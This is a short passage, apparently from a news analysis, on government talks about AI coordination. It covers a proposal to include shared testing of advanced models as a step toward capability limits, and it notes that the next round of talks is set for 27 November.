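The talks therefore fall far short of the strong coordination Assadi has in mind, which would require each power to give up real advantages and verify that the other had done the same. They could still be a first step, since Bessent wanted them to cover ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Common tests could eventually give both sides the shared measure of capability that any limit would need. The governments scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November.
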